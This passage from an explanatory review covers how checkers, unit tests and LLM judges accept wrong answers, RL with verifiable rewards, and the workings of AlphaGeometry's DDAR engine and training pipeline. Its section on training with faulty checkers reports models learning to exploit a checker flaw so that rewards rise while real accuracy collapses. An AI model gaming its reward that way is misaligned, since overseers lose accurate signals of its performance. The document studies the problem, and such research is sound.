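Before checking, the odds that an answer is right are p/(1 − p), and acceptance multiplies them by t/f. The share of accepted answers that are right therefore rises only with a better generator or a higher ratio of t to f. A majority vote among several LLM judges may raise the ratio, but not if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the ratio got slightly worse. On a set of difficult science questions,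 the same procedure cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and improved the results.

### Unit tests

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. A program that fails a correct test is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on an input nobody tested. One task in HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems, asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded every number down to an integer, and it passed because the tests contained only integers.

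Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often this happens. They used the original tests of HumanEval and a similar collection, MBPP, as the checker, and counted a program as correct if it also passed the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For most models they had 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They left out tasks on which the two sets of tests contradicted each other, so the checker in effect never rejected a correct program.

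Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that was wrong rose almost linearly as models got weaker, across several model families. A weak model therefore can't catch up with a strong one, even with unlimited tries, if the strong model's first answer is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers. Several models were in this position relative to GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

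Iyengar reports that tests accept a larger share of wrong programs from stronger models. On HumanEval, they accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. These figures are values of f, the share of wrong programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues looked at the share of passing programs that are wrong, which can still be higher for a weak model because it writes far more wrong programs. For example, if the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, then with these values of f, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

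The extended tests are sometimes wrong too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an inspection of MBPP programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, which found that only about half were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks with broken extended tests, but some of the programs they counted as false acceptances may still have been correct. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, since any f above zero creates a ceiling.

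### When to stop trying

If a wrong program does harm, it can be better to stop early and return nothing. Stroebl and colleagues gave a right program a score of 1, no answer a score of 0, and a wrong program that passed a penalty of between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the tries themselves carried no penalty. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all.

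Each try on a given task is as likely to succeed as the last, but the tasks that remain unsolved after several tries are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The generator gets easy tasks right 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of wrong ones, so an accepted program is right 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. The next table is calculated from these numbers, giving right answers and errors equal and opposite weight.

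| Try | Chance of returning a right program on this try | Chance of returning a wrong one | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% | +0.449 |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% | +0.023 |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% | −0.011 |

The second try is barely worth making, and the third does more harm than good. The best limit on the number of tries varied between real models. For Code Llama and some others, the share of wrong programs rose more slowly with more tries, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

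### Training on whatever passes

Developers also use checkers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average, which can include wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Random errors do less damage here than in filtering. Suppose the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. A right answer then earns t on average and a wrong one earns f, and only the difference pushes the model toward right answers:

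J = t − f

Equivalently, J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. GPT-4's error rates in the Game of 24 give J = 0.69. If its errors were random, its verdicts could therefore be a useful training signal, even though most of the answers it accepted as a filter would be wrong. This is because training averages over many answers, while a filter has to return one. In theory, a model learns more slowly as J falls toward 0, learns nothing at 0, and gets worse below 0.

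The experiments that Gupta and Joshi collected mostly agree with the theory. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. When they reversed half the rewards, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where the theory predicts only slower learning, so the result also depends on the model. This dependence matters for the field because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

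At the same J, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. In a code-generation experiment with J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the checker made no errors. But false rejections also lower scores, and checkers that compare a model's answer with a stored one make many of them. In one set of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Repairing such errors raised a model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

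The worst checker errors are those a model can learn to trigger. If the checker reliably accepts wrong answers with some recognizable feature, and the model sometimes produces that feature, training will reinforce it. Rewards then keep rising while actual accuracy stalls or collapses. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, researchers built one such flaw into an otherwise correct checker, and the trained model scored 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Similar failures have occurred with LLM judges that nobody had deliberately weakened. In one study, however, gaps in MBPP's original tests inflated training rewards but left accuracy on other tests unchanged.

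A low error rate before training therefore offers little protection, because a rare flaw can become common during training. The rate can also rise simply because the generator improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of a language-model checker that caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. Occasionally using a trusted checker helps, but in the arithmetic experiments it had to replace the faulty one on every second training step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty checker.

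## The deduction engine inside AlphaGeometry

DDAR, AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, derives every fact it can from the premises of a geometry problem and checks whether the desired conclusion is among those facts. It combines a deductive database of geometry rules with an algebraic reasoning module. Neither part contains a trained model, and the language model writes none of the deductions.

### The input language

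Points are the only basic objects in the input language. Two points stand for a line, and two lines stand for an angle. Facts about points take the form of predicates. For example, `coll a b c` means that A, B and C lie on one line, `cong a b c d` means that segments AB and CD have equal length, and `cyclic a b c d` means that the four points lie on one circle. The predicates `para` and `perp` express parallel and perpendicular lines.

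The predicate `eqangle a b c d e f g h` means that the angle from line AB to line CD equals the angle from line EF to line GH. These angles are directed, measured counterclockwise from the first line to the second, and angles that differ by 180° count as the same. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) lists nine basic predicates for the original system. The remaining three express equal ratios, an angle of a given size and a ratio of a given value.

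A user states the premises as a series of constructions and the goal as a predicate. Take the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in a point. An altitude is a line through one corner at right angles to the opposite side. Let D be the point where the altitudes from B and C meet. The task is to prove that AD is perpendicular to BC, and in the input language it takes one line:

`a b c = triangle a b c; d = on_tline d c a b, on_tline d b a c ? perp a d b c`

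The term `on_tline d b a c` places D on the line through B perpendicular to AC, and the goal follows the question mark.

Each construction gives the program symbolic facts and instructions for computing coordinates, which the program uses to draw a numerical diagram. The coordinates can carry information that the symbolic facts lack. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), who rebuilt the engine as *Newclid*, give the example of a triangle's incenter and excenters. The incenter is the center of the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides. An excenter is the center of a circle outside the triangle that touches one side and the extensions of the other two. Both constructions give the engine the same symbolic facts about angle bisectors, so only the coordinates show which point the problem means.

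### The deductive database

The database applies rules of the form

if P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₖ, then Q

where each P and the Q are predicates about points. One rule covers the midpoints of two sides of a triangle: if E is the midpoint of AB and F is the midpoint of AC, then EF is parallel to BC. Another is the inscribed angle theorem: if A, B, P and Q lie on one circle, then the angle from PA to PB equals the angle from QA to QB.

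To apply a rule, the program looks for points in the figure that satisfy all the rule's conditions, then adds the conclusion to the known facts. A new fact may satisfy the remaining conditions of another rule, so the program repeats this until a full round produces nothing new. The result is the deduction closure, the set of all facts that the rules can derive from the premises. The process must end because no rule adds a point, and a fixed set of points allows only finitely many statements of these kinds.

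Finding the points that fit a rule takes far more work than adding the conclusion. A statement about two equal angles has eight places for points, so in a figure with 20 points there are 20^8, or about 26 billion, ways to fill them. Trinh and colleagues reduce the work by storing the facts in a graph. If the engine finds that A, B and C are collinear and that A, B and D are too, it records one line with four points instead of deriving and storing every combination. When the program writes out a proof, it adds the steps that the graph let it skip.

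The rule list includes the theorem that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, so DDAR should be able to prove the first section's example in one step, without the midpoint D. The altitude theorem better illustrates the engine's limits, because the original list has no rule for it.

### Algebraic reasoning

Many steps in geometry proofs consist of adding and subtracting angles, or of combining ratios. There are too many combinations to write a separate rule for each, so Trinh and colleagues expressed facts about angles and ratios as linear equations. Each line has a direction, measured as its angle from a fixed horizontal line, and the angle between two lines is the difference between their directions. Ratios also become differences if the program stores the logarithm of each length, since log(AB/CD) = log AB − log CD.

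| Fact | Equation |
|---|---|
| AB is parallel to CD | d(AB) = d(CD) |
| AB is perpendicular to CD | d(CD) = d(AB) + π/2 |
| The angle from AB to CD equals the angle from EF to GH | d(CD) − d(AB) = d(GH) − d(EF) |
| AB : CD = EF : GH | log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH |

Another set of equations handles ordinary distances. It has a variable for the position of each point along each line, so a distance is the difference between two positions. The program treats constants such as π as extra variables.

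It then solves each set of equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method of adding multiples of equations to one another until each contains as few unknowns as possible. Trinh and colleagues illustrate it with three equations in five unknowns:

a − b = b − c
d − c = a − d
b − c = c − e

With everything moved to one side, each equation becomes a row of coefficients.

| Equation | a | b | c | d | e |
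|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − 2b + c = 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −a − c + 2d = 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| b − 2c + e = 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the first two rows cancels a and c and leaves −2b + 2d = 0, so b = d. The third row then gives c = 0.5d + 0.5e, and substituting both results into the first gives a = 1.5d − 0.5e. Every unknown is now a combination of d and e. To find new facts, the program tests all choices of up to four unknowns for equalities of the form x₁ = x₂, x₁ − x₂ = x₂ − x₃ or x₁ − x₂ = x₃ − x₄. In this example it finds b = d, which is not one of the three original equations.

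The calculation treats the unknowns as ordinary numbers, such as logarithms of lengths. Directions need more care because directions that differ by 180° describe the same line, so 2b = 2d means that b and d are either equal or at right angles. For example, the equation a − b = b − c holds whether b is the inner or the outer bisector of the angle between lines a and c, so one has to look at the diagram to tell which it is.

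The method is also limited to linear equations. The Pythagorean theorem involves squares of lengths, and Sicca and colleagues found that DDAR could not use it.

### How the two parts work together

The engine alternates between the two parts. If the database finds that AB is parallel to CD, the program adds a row to the table of directions, with 1 in the column for AB and −1 in the column for CD. Elimination may then show that two angles are equal, which may satisfy a condition of another rule. The loop ends when neither part finds anything new, usually within a few seconds and at most a few minutes, according to Trinh and colleagues.

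On the altitude problem, DDAR stops in its second round without reaching the goal. If someone adds the point E where BD meets AC, it finds a proof in three rounds:

1. BD is perpendicular to AC, and CD is perpendicular to AB. Turning lines AC and AB by a right angle gives the directions of BD and CD, so the angle between AC and AB equals the angle between BD and CD. In the triangles BEA and CED, the angles at A and D are therefore equal.
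2. Both triangles also have a right angle at E. By the rule for two equal angles, they are similar, so EB : EC = EA : ED.
3. The triangles BEC and AED have a right angle at E too, and the sides next to it are in the proportion just found. By another rule they are similar, so the angle from BD to BC equals the angle from AC to AD.
4. As an equation, this is d(BC) − d(BD) = d(AD) − d(AC). Rearranging gives d(AD) − d(BC) = d(AC) − d(BD), which is a right angle. So AD is perpendicular to BC.

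Neither part could have completed this proof alone, because the rules for similar triangles require equal angles from the directions, and the final step requires angles from the similar triangles.

### Recovering a short proof

By the time the engine reaches the goal, it has usually derived many facts that the proof does not need. To leave these out, it uses a procedure called traceback, which works backwards from the goal to the premises and collects the facts each step depends on. The same fact often has several derivations, and the program looks for the one that directly uses the fewest other facts.

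The engine's method for finding the smallest set of supporting facts depends on the kind of fact. For equalities, it keeps a graph of the ones it derived directly. If it has derived a = b, b = c, c = d and also a = d, a breadth-first search finds the direct link from a to d and leaves out b and c. For points on a common line or circle, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so the engine uses a fast greedy method that may miss it.

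For a fact from the algebra, it has to find which of the original equations contributed. Let A be the matrix of coefficients, with one row per equation, and let t be the row for the new fact. The program looks for vectors x and y of non-negative whole numbers that

minimize Σ(xᵢ + yᵢ) subject to Aᵀ(x − y) = t

Here xᵢ is how many times equation i is added and yᵢ is how many times it is subtracted. With b = d written as −2b + 2d = 0, the solution adds the first and second equations once each and doesn't use the third, so the proof will cite only the first two.

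Even if every step has as few parents as possible, the proof may still contain an unnecessary point. The original AlphaGeometry removes each subset of the auxiliary points and runs DDAR again to see whether the goal still follows. The number of subsets doubles with every point, reaching about a million for 20 points. When generating training problems, AlphaGeometry2 instead tries removing the points one at a time, starting with those that no other point depends on, and leaves out each one that is unnecessary. This takes only one check per point, but the result may not be the smallest possible set.

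Traceback can show that a theorem holds more generally than its author intended. In the translated version of problem 1 from the 2004 IMO, O is the midpoint of BC, and the goal is to prove that P lies on line BC. Trinh and colleagues found that the proof never used the midpoint condition. The original problem also requires P to lie between B and C, which the proof doesn't establish.

### What the engine reads off the diagram

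A DDAR proof can be trusted to the extent that DDAR's rules are true and the program applies them correctly. People chose the rules in advance, and each is a theorem that a mathematician can check. But some rules have conditions that DDAR checks in the numerical diagram instead of deducing.

One such condition is orientation, meaning whether the corners of a triangle run clockwise or counterclockwise in the order given. Two triangles can have two pairs of sides in the same proportion, and equal directed angles between those sides, without being similar, because a counterclockwise turn of 60° and a clockwise turn of 120° are the same directed angle. A rule that infers similarity from these facts is correct only if the triangles also have the same orientation. Other rules require that two points are distinct, that three points are not collinear, or that two points lie on the same side of a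 third. The engine's rules and equations mostly derive equalities and are of little use for checking these conditions.

The program checks them using the coordinates of one diagram, although the theorem covers every figure that fits the premises. This causes no trouble in the altitude proof, because a short calculation with coordinates shows that BEC and AED have the same orientation whenever ABC has no right angle. (If it has one, D coincides with a corner and one of the lines in the problem is undefined.) But DDAR never does that calculation. If the orientation in a theorem varied from figure to figure, DDAR's proof would cover only the figures with the same orientation as the diagram.

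Trinh and colleagues say that both parts of DDAR are deterministic and depend only on the premises. But Sicca and colleagues found that its proofs changed from run to run, because the program places points partly at random, which changes the orientation of triangles. In the published proof of problem 2 from the 2009 IMO, the auxiliary point D is one of the two points where two circles meet. The program chose between them at random and didn't record its choice. With the other point, two steps of the written proof are false, and DDAR can't find a proof. The theorem doesn't mention D, so proving it with one suitable choice is enough, but a reader would have to work out which point the proof needs.

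Papers disagree about how serious this is. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes the combined engine as logically sound, while *LeanGeo* (2025) warns that reliance on diagrams can make such systems unsound. *Euclean* (2026) lists three problems. The first two are real gaps, since the engine takes orientation from random diagrams and checks conditions such as non-collinearity without formal proof. The third objection, that the inscribed angle rule is false in general, would be right for ordinary angles, since a chord can subtend 60° at a point on one side and 120° at a point on the other. But AlphaGeometry uses directed angles, which are equal in this case, so the rule is correct for distinct points.

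Reading conditions off a diagram can also let the engine prove more. Sicca and colleagues argued that DDAR could not solve problem 6 from 2008 or problem 3 from 2021, because the premises it can express also fit figures in which the conclusion is false. In the 2021 problem, a point must lie inside a triangle, and DDAR's language cannot express this. AlphaGeometry2 has since solved both problems. This was probably possible because a step that depends on orientation can hold in the intended figure and fail in the others. Such a proof is valid only for figures like the one in the diagram, so its conditions have to be visible.

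AlphaGeometry2 still takes some facts from the diagram, but its proofs state them explicitly, using the predicates `sameclock` for two triangles with the same orientation, `noverlap` for distinct points and `lessthan` for one segment being shorter than another. A reader can therefore find these facts and check whether they always hold.

### Why a failed run proves nothing

The altitude theorem is true, but DDAR can't prove it from the original four points because it doesn't add points itself. This is the main reason the engine is incomplete.

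The engine can also fail when it has all the points it needs. Problem 1 from the 2008 IMO is to prove that six points lie on one circle. Sicca and colleagues gave the original engine four suitable auxiliary points, and it still found no proof. It lacked two elementary facts. One is that if three points on a circle are equally far from some point, so is any fourth point on the circle. AlphaGeometry2's engine also lacks some techniques, such as inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into lines. A longer proof can sometimes avoid a missing technique, but it may need many more auxiliary points.

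Before starting a proof, the program checks whether the goal is true in the diagram's coordinates, which gives some evidence about whether it is true in general. If the goal is false there, the program draws another diagram, because the first may have violated a condition that the language can't express. The original version could repeat this forever if the goal was false in every diagram. If the goal is true in the diagram, the engine still has to prove it, and a failed search doesn't show whether the goal is false or is true but can't be proved with the engine's rules.

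### AlphaGeometry2's engine

Google DeepMind rebuilt DDAR for AlphaGeometry2. The new engine has roughly the same logical strength as the original, but it can also handle two names for the same point, an important ability the original lacked. Suppose that lines *a* and *b* meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a circle. It may be easier to start from the circle, so the language model proposes a point X′ where line *a* meets the circle, and the engine proves that X′ also lies on *b*. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so X and X′ are the same, and X lies on the circle. Once the engine has proved that two points coincide, it can use every fact about one for the other.

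The new engine also accepts points that satisfy more than two conditions. The original could draw each point as the intersection of two lines or circles, but that doesn't work if, for example, a triangle's incenter I must also be twice as far from A as from B. For such problems, Chervonyi and colleagues start from rough positions and adjust all the coordinates together by numerical optimization until every condition holds. This produced diagrams for 43 of 44 IMO problems within an hour.

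Most of the other changes made the engine faster. AlphaGeometry may run DDAR thousands of times on one problem, with different auxiliary points each time, so a faster engine lets it try more points. In the worst case, the original engine's search for similar triangles took time proportional to the eighth power of the number of points. AlphaGeometry2 goes through each triple of points once, computes a description of the triangle's shape, and stores the triangle in a hash table, which groups items with the same description. Triangles in the same group are similar, so the program doesn't have to compare all pairs.

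The search for four points on a circle works similarly. For every point X and segment AB, the program stores the combination of A, B and the angle AXB. If another point Y produces the same combination, then A, B, X and Y lie on one circle, by the converse of the inscribed angle theorem.

These descriptions are symbolic, so two triangles that only look similar in the diagram do not match. The algebra module rewrites each angle and length in terms of the unknowns left after elimination, and two quantities get the same expression only if the known equations make them equal. In the earlier example, b and d would both become d. The module also derives facts about parallel and perpendicular lines, which let Chervonyi and colleagues remove the separate rules for those facts.

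They also rewrote the elimination step from Python to C++, which runs much faster. They measured the combined effect on 25 IMO problems that DDAR can't solve without auxiliary points, so the engine had to compute the full closure instead of stopping early at the goal. The average time over 50 runs fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4, a factor of more than 300.

### Newclid and GenesisGeo

Newclid, Sicca and colleagues' rebuild of the engine, mainly made its reasoning easier to inspect. The original code contained steps missing from its list of rules, and its proofs often gave no reason for a step. Newclid labels these hidden steps, names the rule behind each deduction and states orientation as an explicit condition. A user can also keep the random choices in a diagram fixed to reproduce a proof, and the program stops after 10,000 unsuccessful diagrams instead of continuing indefinitely.

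Sicca and colleagues also tested which additional rules helped. Six well-known theorems, including the altitude theorem and Pappus's theorem, shortened some proofs but solved no new problems in their set of 30. Simple facts were more useful, and adding the two missing ones about circles let Newclid prove the 2008 problem with the four points that a person had supplied. Newclid can also use the Pythagorean theorem, through special code that calculates the third side of a right triangle from the other two. Checking each rule's simplest conditions first, to rule out unsuitable points early, reduced the running time by a little over 10%.

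Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GenesisGeo*, rebuilt the engine in C++ and report that it runs about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's. Before looking for a symbolic proof that two angles or ratios are equal, their program compares the values in the diagram and drops the pairs that differ. This filter can't introduce a false fact, because every remaining pair still needs a symbolic proof.

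Zhu and colleagues removed rules that followed from others and added several new ones. One is that two different lines meet in at most one point, which lets the engine prove that two names refer to the same point. Another is that when a line through a point P crosses a circle at A and B, the product PA · PB depends only on the circle's radius and the distance from P to its center. The equation for this rule contains products and squares, so it extends the algebra beyond the original engine's linear equations. Using the new engine and a language model that also takes the diagram as input, they found a proof of problem 6 from the 2008 IMO that needs only two auxiliary points. An IMO gold medalist confirmed that the proof was correct.

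## How the language model and the engine take turns

When DDAR stops without reaching the goal, AlphaGeometry's language model generates a new point, since DDAR never adds points to the figure itself. AlphaGeometry adds the point to the problem and runs DDAR again. The two programs alternate until DDAR reaches the goal or the system reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

### The loop on a simple triangle

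Trinh and colleagues explain the loop with the isosceles triangle from the first section, assuming the engine has no rule for the triangle's equal angles. When the engine stalls, the model reads the premises and the goal as text and writes a construction that makes D the midpoint of BC. The program adds D to the diagram and gives the engine two new facts, that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on one line. The engine then uses these facts to complete the proof by congruent triangles. The finished proof has one line from the model and two from the engine.

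In a real run, the model offers several candidates. On the altitude theorem, with a limit of two per round, one candidate put E where the circle centered at C with radius AB meets the circle centered at B with radius AC. The other was `e : C a c e 02 C b d e 03`, which means that E is collinear with A and C and also with B and D. The numbers are labels that let later steps refer to these facts. AlphaGeometry ranks candidates by a score based on the probabilities the model assigned to their text. The collinear point scored slightly higher, so DDAR tried it first and found the three-round proof given in the previous section without having to try the circles.

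If no candidate leads to a proof, the system keeps the most promising ones and, for each, uses the model to generate another point to add to the figure. The model's input now includes the original problem and the points already added, so a later construction can build on an earlier one.

### Problem 4 from the 2024 IMO

AlphaGeometry2 solved a much harder problem with one added point. The problem starts with a triangle ABC in which AB < AC < BC. I is the incenter, and X is the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches the inscribed circle. Y is the point on BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches it. Line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that

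∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°

The difficulty is angle KIL, whose sides run from the incenter I to the midpoints K and L. Adding and subtracting the triangle's angles is not enough to find it, and contestants usually turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. Chervonyi and colleagues report that the language model instead proposed a point E on line BI such that angle AEB is 90°.

Point E helps because the figure already contains a matching right angle, BIY. Triangles ABE and YBI each have a right angle and half of the angle at B, so they are similar. E also connects L to the rest of the figure. L is the midpoint of the longest side of the right triangle AEB, so it is equally far from A, B and E, which leads to a second pair of similar triangles, ALE and IPC.

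The engine then compares side ratios to show that triangle AKI is similar to BPY and triangle ALI is similar to CPX, so ∠AIK = ∠BYP and ∠AIL = ∠CXP. (Chervonyi and colleagues print the last angle as ∠CPX, but the similar triangles give ∠CXP.) Angles AIK and AIL add up to ∠KIL. Angles BYP and CXP are the angles of triangle PXY at Y and X, and the triangle's third angle is ∠YPX, so ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

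According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the system took 19 seconds to solve the problem once it had the formal statement, which people had written by hand. Chervonyi and colleagues say only that it took less than 30 seconds. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected that year's problems, gave the solution all seven points.

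Other problems need many more points. One from the 2009 shortlist, a list of candidates for that year's IMO, concerns a triangle ABC with incenter I. The points X, Y and Z are the incenters of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB, and the task is to prove that if XYZ is equilateral, ABC is too. Chervonyi and colleagues knew only of solutions by calculation or by contradiction. AlphaGeometry2 found one that uses only angles and ratios, after adding 13 points. Nine of them are centers of circles through three points of the figure. Another is the reflection of Z in line BI, which the engine proves is the same point as X.

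### A construction cannot be false

AlphaGeometry uses only constructions from the language model, such as "D is the midpoint of BC", which is an instruction to add the point D. "AD is perpendicular to BC" would be a claim, false in most triangles, and AlphaGeometry leaves all claims to DDAR.

A proposal may still be unusable because it breaks the grammar of the formal language, refers to a point that doesn't exist, or describes something geometrically impossible, such as the intersection of two parallel lines. The program detects these errors when it reads the text and tries to draw the point, and it discards the proposal. A valid point that doesn't help only makes the search longer. If it is still in the figure when another point leads to a proof, the program removes it during pruning.

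A construction can contain a hidden claim if it sets too many conditions. If the model could write "let D be the midpoint of BC, with AD perpendicular to BC", an engine that accepted this could prove that every triangle is isosceles, because such a point exists only when AB = AC. The original AlphaGeometry guards against this by allowing at most two conditions per point, since a point defined that way generally exists and adds no assumption about the rest of the figure.

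An added point that must meet even two conditions may not exist in some figures, since a line can miss a circle. The program checks whether the point exists in the diagram it has drawn, so the resulting proof covers only figures in which the point exists. Some of DDAR's rules depend on the diagram in the same way.

With that exception, the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on where its added points came from. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* replaces the language model with hand-written heuristics and random choices, and its proofs are no less reliable. The same paper reports that one of the 25 proofs that Trinh and colleagues announced for IMO problems is wrong. A better language model might not have prevented this, because the model wrote none of the deductions. The error must have come from the engine, its use of the diagram,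 or the formal statement of the problem.

### If the model writes the whole proof

Chervonyi and colleagues also tested how well AlphaGeometry2's language models write the deductions themselves, which the models can attempt because they were trained on whole proofs. The models wrote 32 proofs for each IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024.

To check a step, they gave a fresh copy of DDAR the step's stated premises and allowed it to use only the rule that the step named. The step passed if DDAR derived the conclusion and the conclusion was also true in the diagram. Some of the steps that failed named a theorem or cited an earlier step that did not exist, and in others the conclusion did not follow from the premises by the named rule.

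The models made few grammatical mistakes, and most of their steps were valid, counting correct steps that DDAR could not verify. Small models did about as well as large ones. Chervonyi and colleagues see these results as a sign that language models could eventually do without symbolic engines. But without further training, these models could not write a complete proof, unlike the general-purpose models in the second section.

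One bad step invalidates a proof, and proofs in this language are long, so a model needs more than a high share of valid steps. *AlphaGeometry*, Google DeepMind's article announcing the system, reports a 109-step proof of problem 3 from 2015. A model that got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 109 right only about a third of the time. In AlphaGeometry's proof, the language model supplied three points and the engine did the rest.

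### Training data from random figures

A language model needs many examples to learn which points are useful, but people had written very few geometry proofs in a formal language. Trinh and colleagues therefore used DDAR to produce the examples, starting from random figures instead of problems written by people.

Their program builds a figure by choosing constructions at random from a fixed list, such as taking a midpoint, an incenter or a point that forms a given angle. It adds them one at a time, which prevents the premises from contradicting each other. The program generated nearly a billion sets of premises in this way. DDAR then computes the deduction closure of each figure, and every fact in the closure is a theorem that someone could set as a problem. For each fact N, traceback finds the premises P that its proof uses and the steps G(N) that lead from P to N. The result is a problem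 with a complete solution:

(premises, conclusion, proof) = (P, N, G(N))

These examples teach a model to deduce, but not to add points, because every point in the proof is already in the premises. To obtain constructions, the program compares the premises that the proof uses with those needed to state the conclusion. Let C(N) be the premises needed to construct the points that N mentions. The auxiliary constructions are then

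P \ C(N)

meaning everything in P that is not in C(N). Trinh and colleagues call this the dependency difference.

The altitude theorem is an example. Suppose a random figure contains a triangle ABC, the point D where the altitudes from B and C meet, and the point E where BD meets AC. DDAR derives that AD is perpendicular to BC, and traceback finds that the proof used E. But the conclusion involves only A, B, C and D, and one can construct all four without E. The program therefore moves E from the premises to the beginning of the proof. The finished example is a problem with four points and a solution that starts by adding a fifth.

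E was in the figure by chance, so no program had to search for this construction, and its usefulness became clear only after DDAR had found the proof. But the model has to learn the reverse task of guessing the fifth point from the other four.

Trinh and colleagues ran the process on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. It produced about 500 million examples, and 100 million remained after they removed duplicates. About 9 million of those contain at least one auxiliary construction. Without pruning, many examples would teach the model to add points the proof doesn't need.

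The random process rediscovered some known theorems, including nearly 20 problems from a collection of 231 textbook exercises, competition problems and famous results. It did not produce any of the 30 IMO problems that Trinh and colleagues used as a test, so the model could not have memorized those answers. Most of the examples are much easier than IMO problems. Only about 0.05% have proofs longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the test, although the longest has 247 steps.

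Because DDAR generated the proofs, the examples are as reliable as its rules and diagram checks. They are also limited to theorems that DDAR can prove. This suits their purpose, since a point helps only if DDAR can use it. A system with different rules might need different points.

To use the same method in another field, researchers would need a formal definition of its objects, a way to generate random premises, a symbolic engine and a traceback procedure. Trinh and colleagues expect combinatorics to be difficult because its formal definitions are still at an early stage. Building a strong engine for any field also takes expert knowledge.

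### The original model and beam search

The program writes each example as one line of text, with the premises first, then the conclusion, then the proof. Given a new problem's premises and conclusion, the model writes what usually follows them in such lines, which is the start of a proof.

AlphaGeometry's model is small, with 151 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a vocabulary of 757 tokens. The general tokenizer that Chervonyi and colleagues later tried has about 300,000 tokens. Trinh and colleagues trained the model from scratch on synthetic proofs alone, so it learned no English and no other mathematics. They trained it first on all 100 million examples, then on only the 9 million with constructions. Many proofs in the first stage contained only deduction steps. The model never has to write these steps during a search, but training on them teaches it what the engine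 can derive.

The model's best guess is often wrong, so AlphaGeometry uses beam search to follow many guesses at once. In each round, the model proposes up to 32 constructions for each current figure, and DDAR runs on every resulting figure. If none gives a proof, the system keeps the 512 highest-scoring figures and starts another round, for at most 16 rounds.

The first round therefore has at most 32 engine runs, the second at most 1,024, and each later round at most 16,384 (512 × 32). A problem still unsolved after all 16 rounds could take about 230,000 runs. Trinh and colleagues gave each problem four graphics processors for the language model, and the 30 test problems shared 10,000 ordinary processors for DDAR.

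The ranking uses only the model's scores, so when DDAR fails on a figure, that figure ranks no higher even if DDAR derived many new facts about it. The model doesn't receive those facts either. In the original system, DDAR's failure in effect only prompts the model to propose another point.

### AlphaGeometry2's models and sampling

Chervonyi and colleagues trained new models on about 300 million synthetic theorems. The random figures were up to twice as large as before, and the proofs had up to ten times as many steps. Half of the examples contained auxiliary points, compared with 9% in the original data, so a second training stage was no longer necessary.

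The new data also includes problems about movement, such as proving that one point stays on a fixed circle while another moves along a line. To find them, the program records which points control the movement of each point in a random figure. Suppose DDAR proves that AB = CD, and moving some other point moves A but not B, C or D. Then A stays at the same distance from B, so it moves on a fixed circle. The program turns this into a theorem, and B, C and D become auxiliary constructions.

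The models use the architecture of Gemini, Google's family of general language models, and the largest described in detail has 3.3 billion parameters. Chervonyi and colleagues trained some from scratch in the formal language. They took others that had already learned mathematics from ordinary text and trained them further on geometry problems translated into English. A third group also received the diagram as an image. Neither the prior mathematical training nor the image improved results when a model ran alone. But the models proposed slightly different points, so using several together solved more problems.

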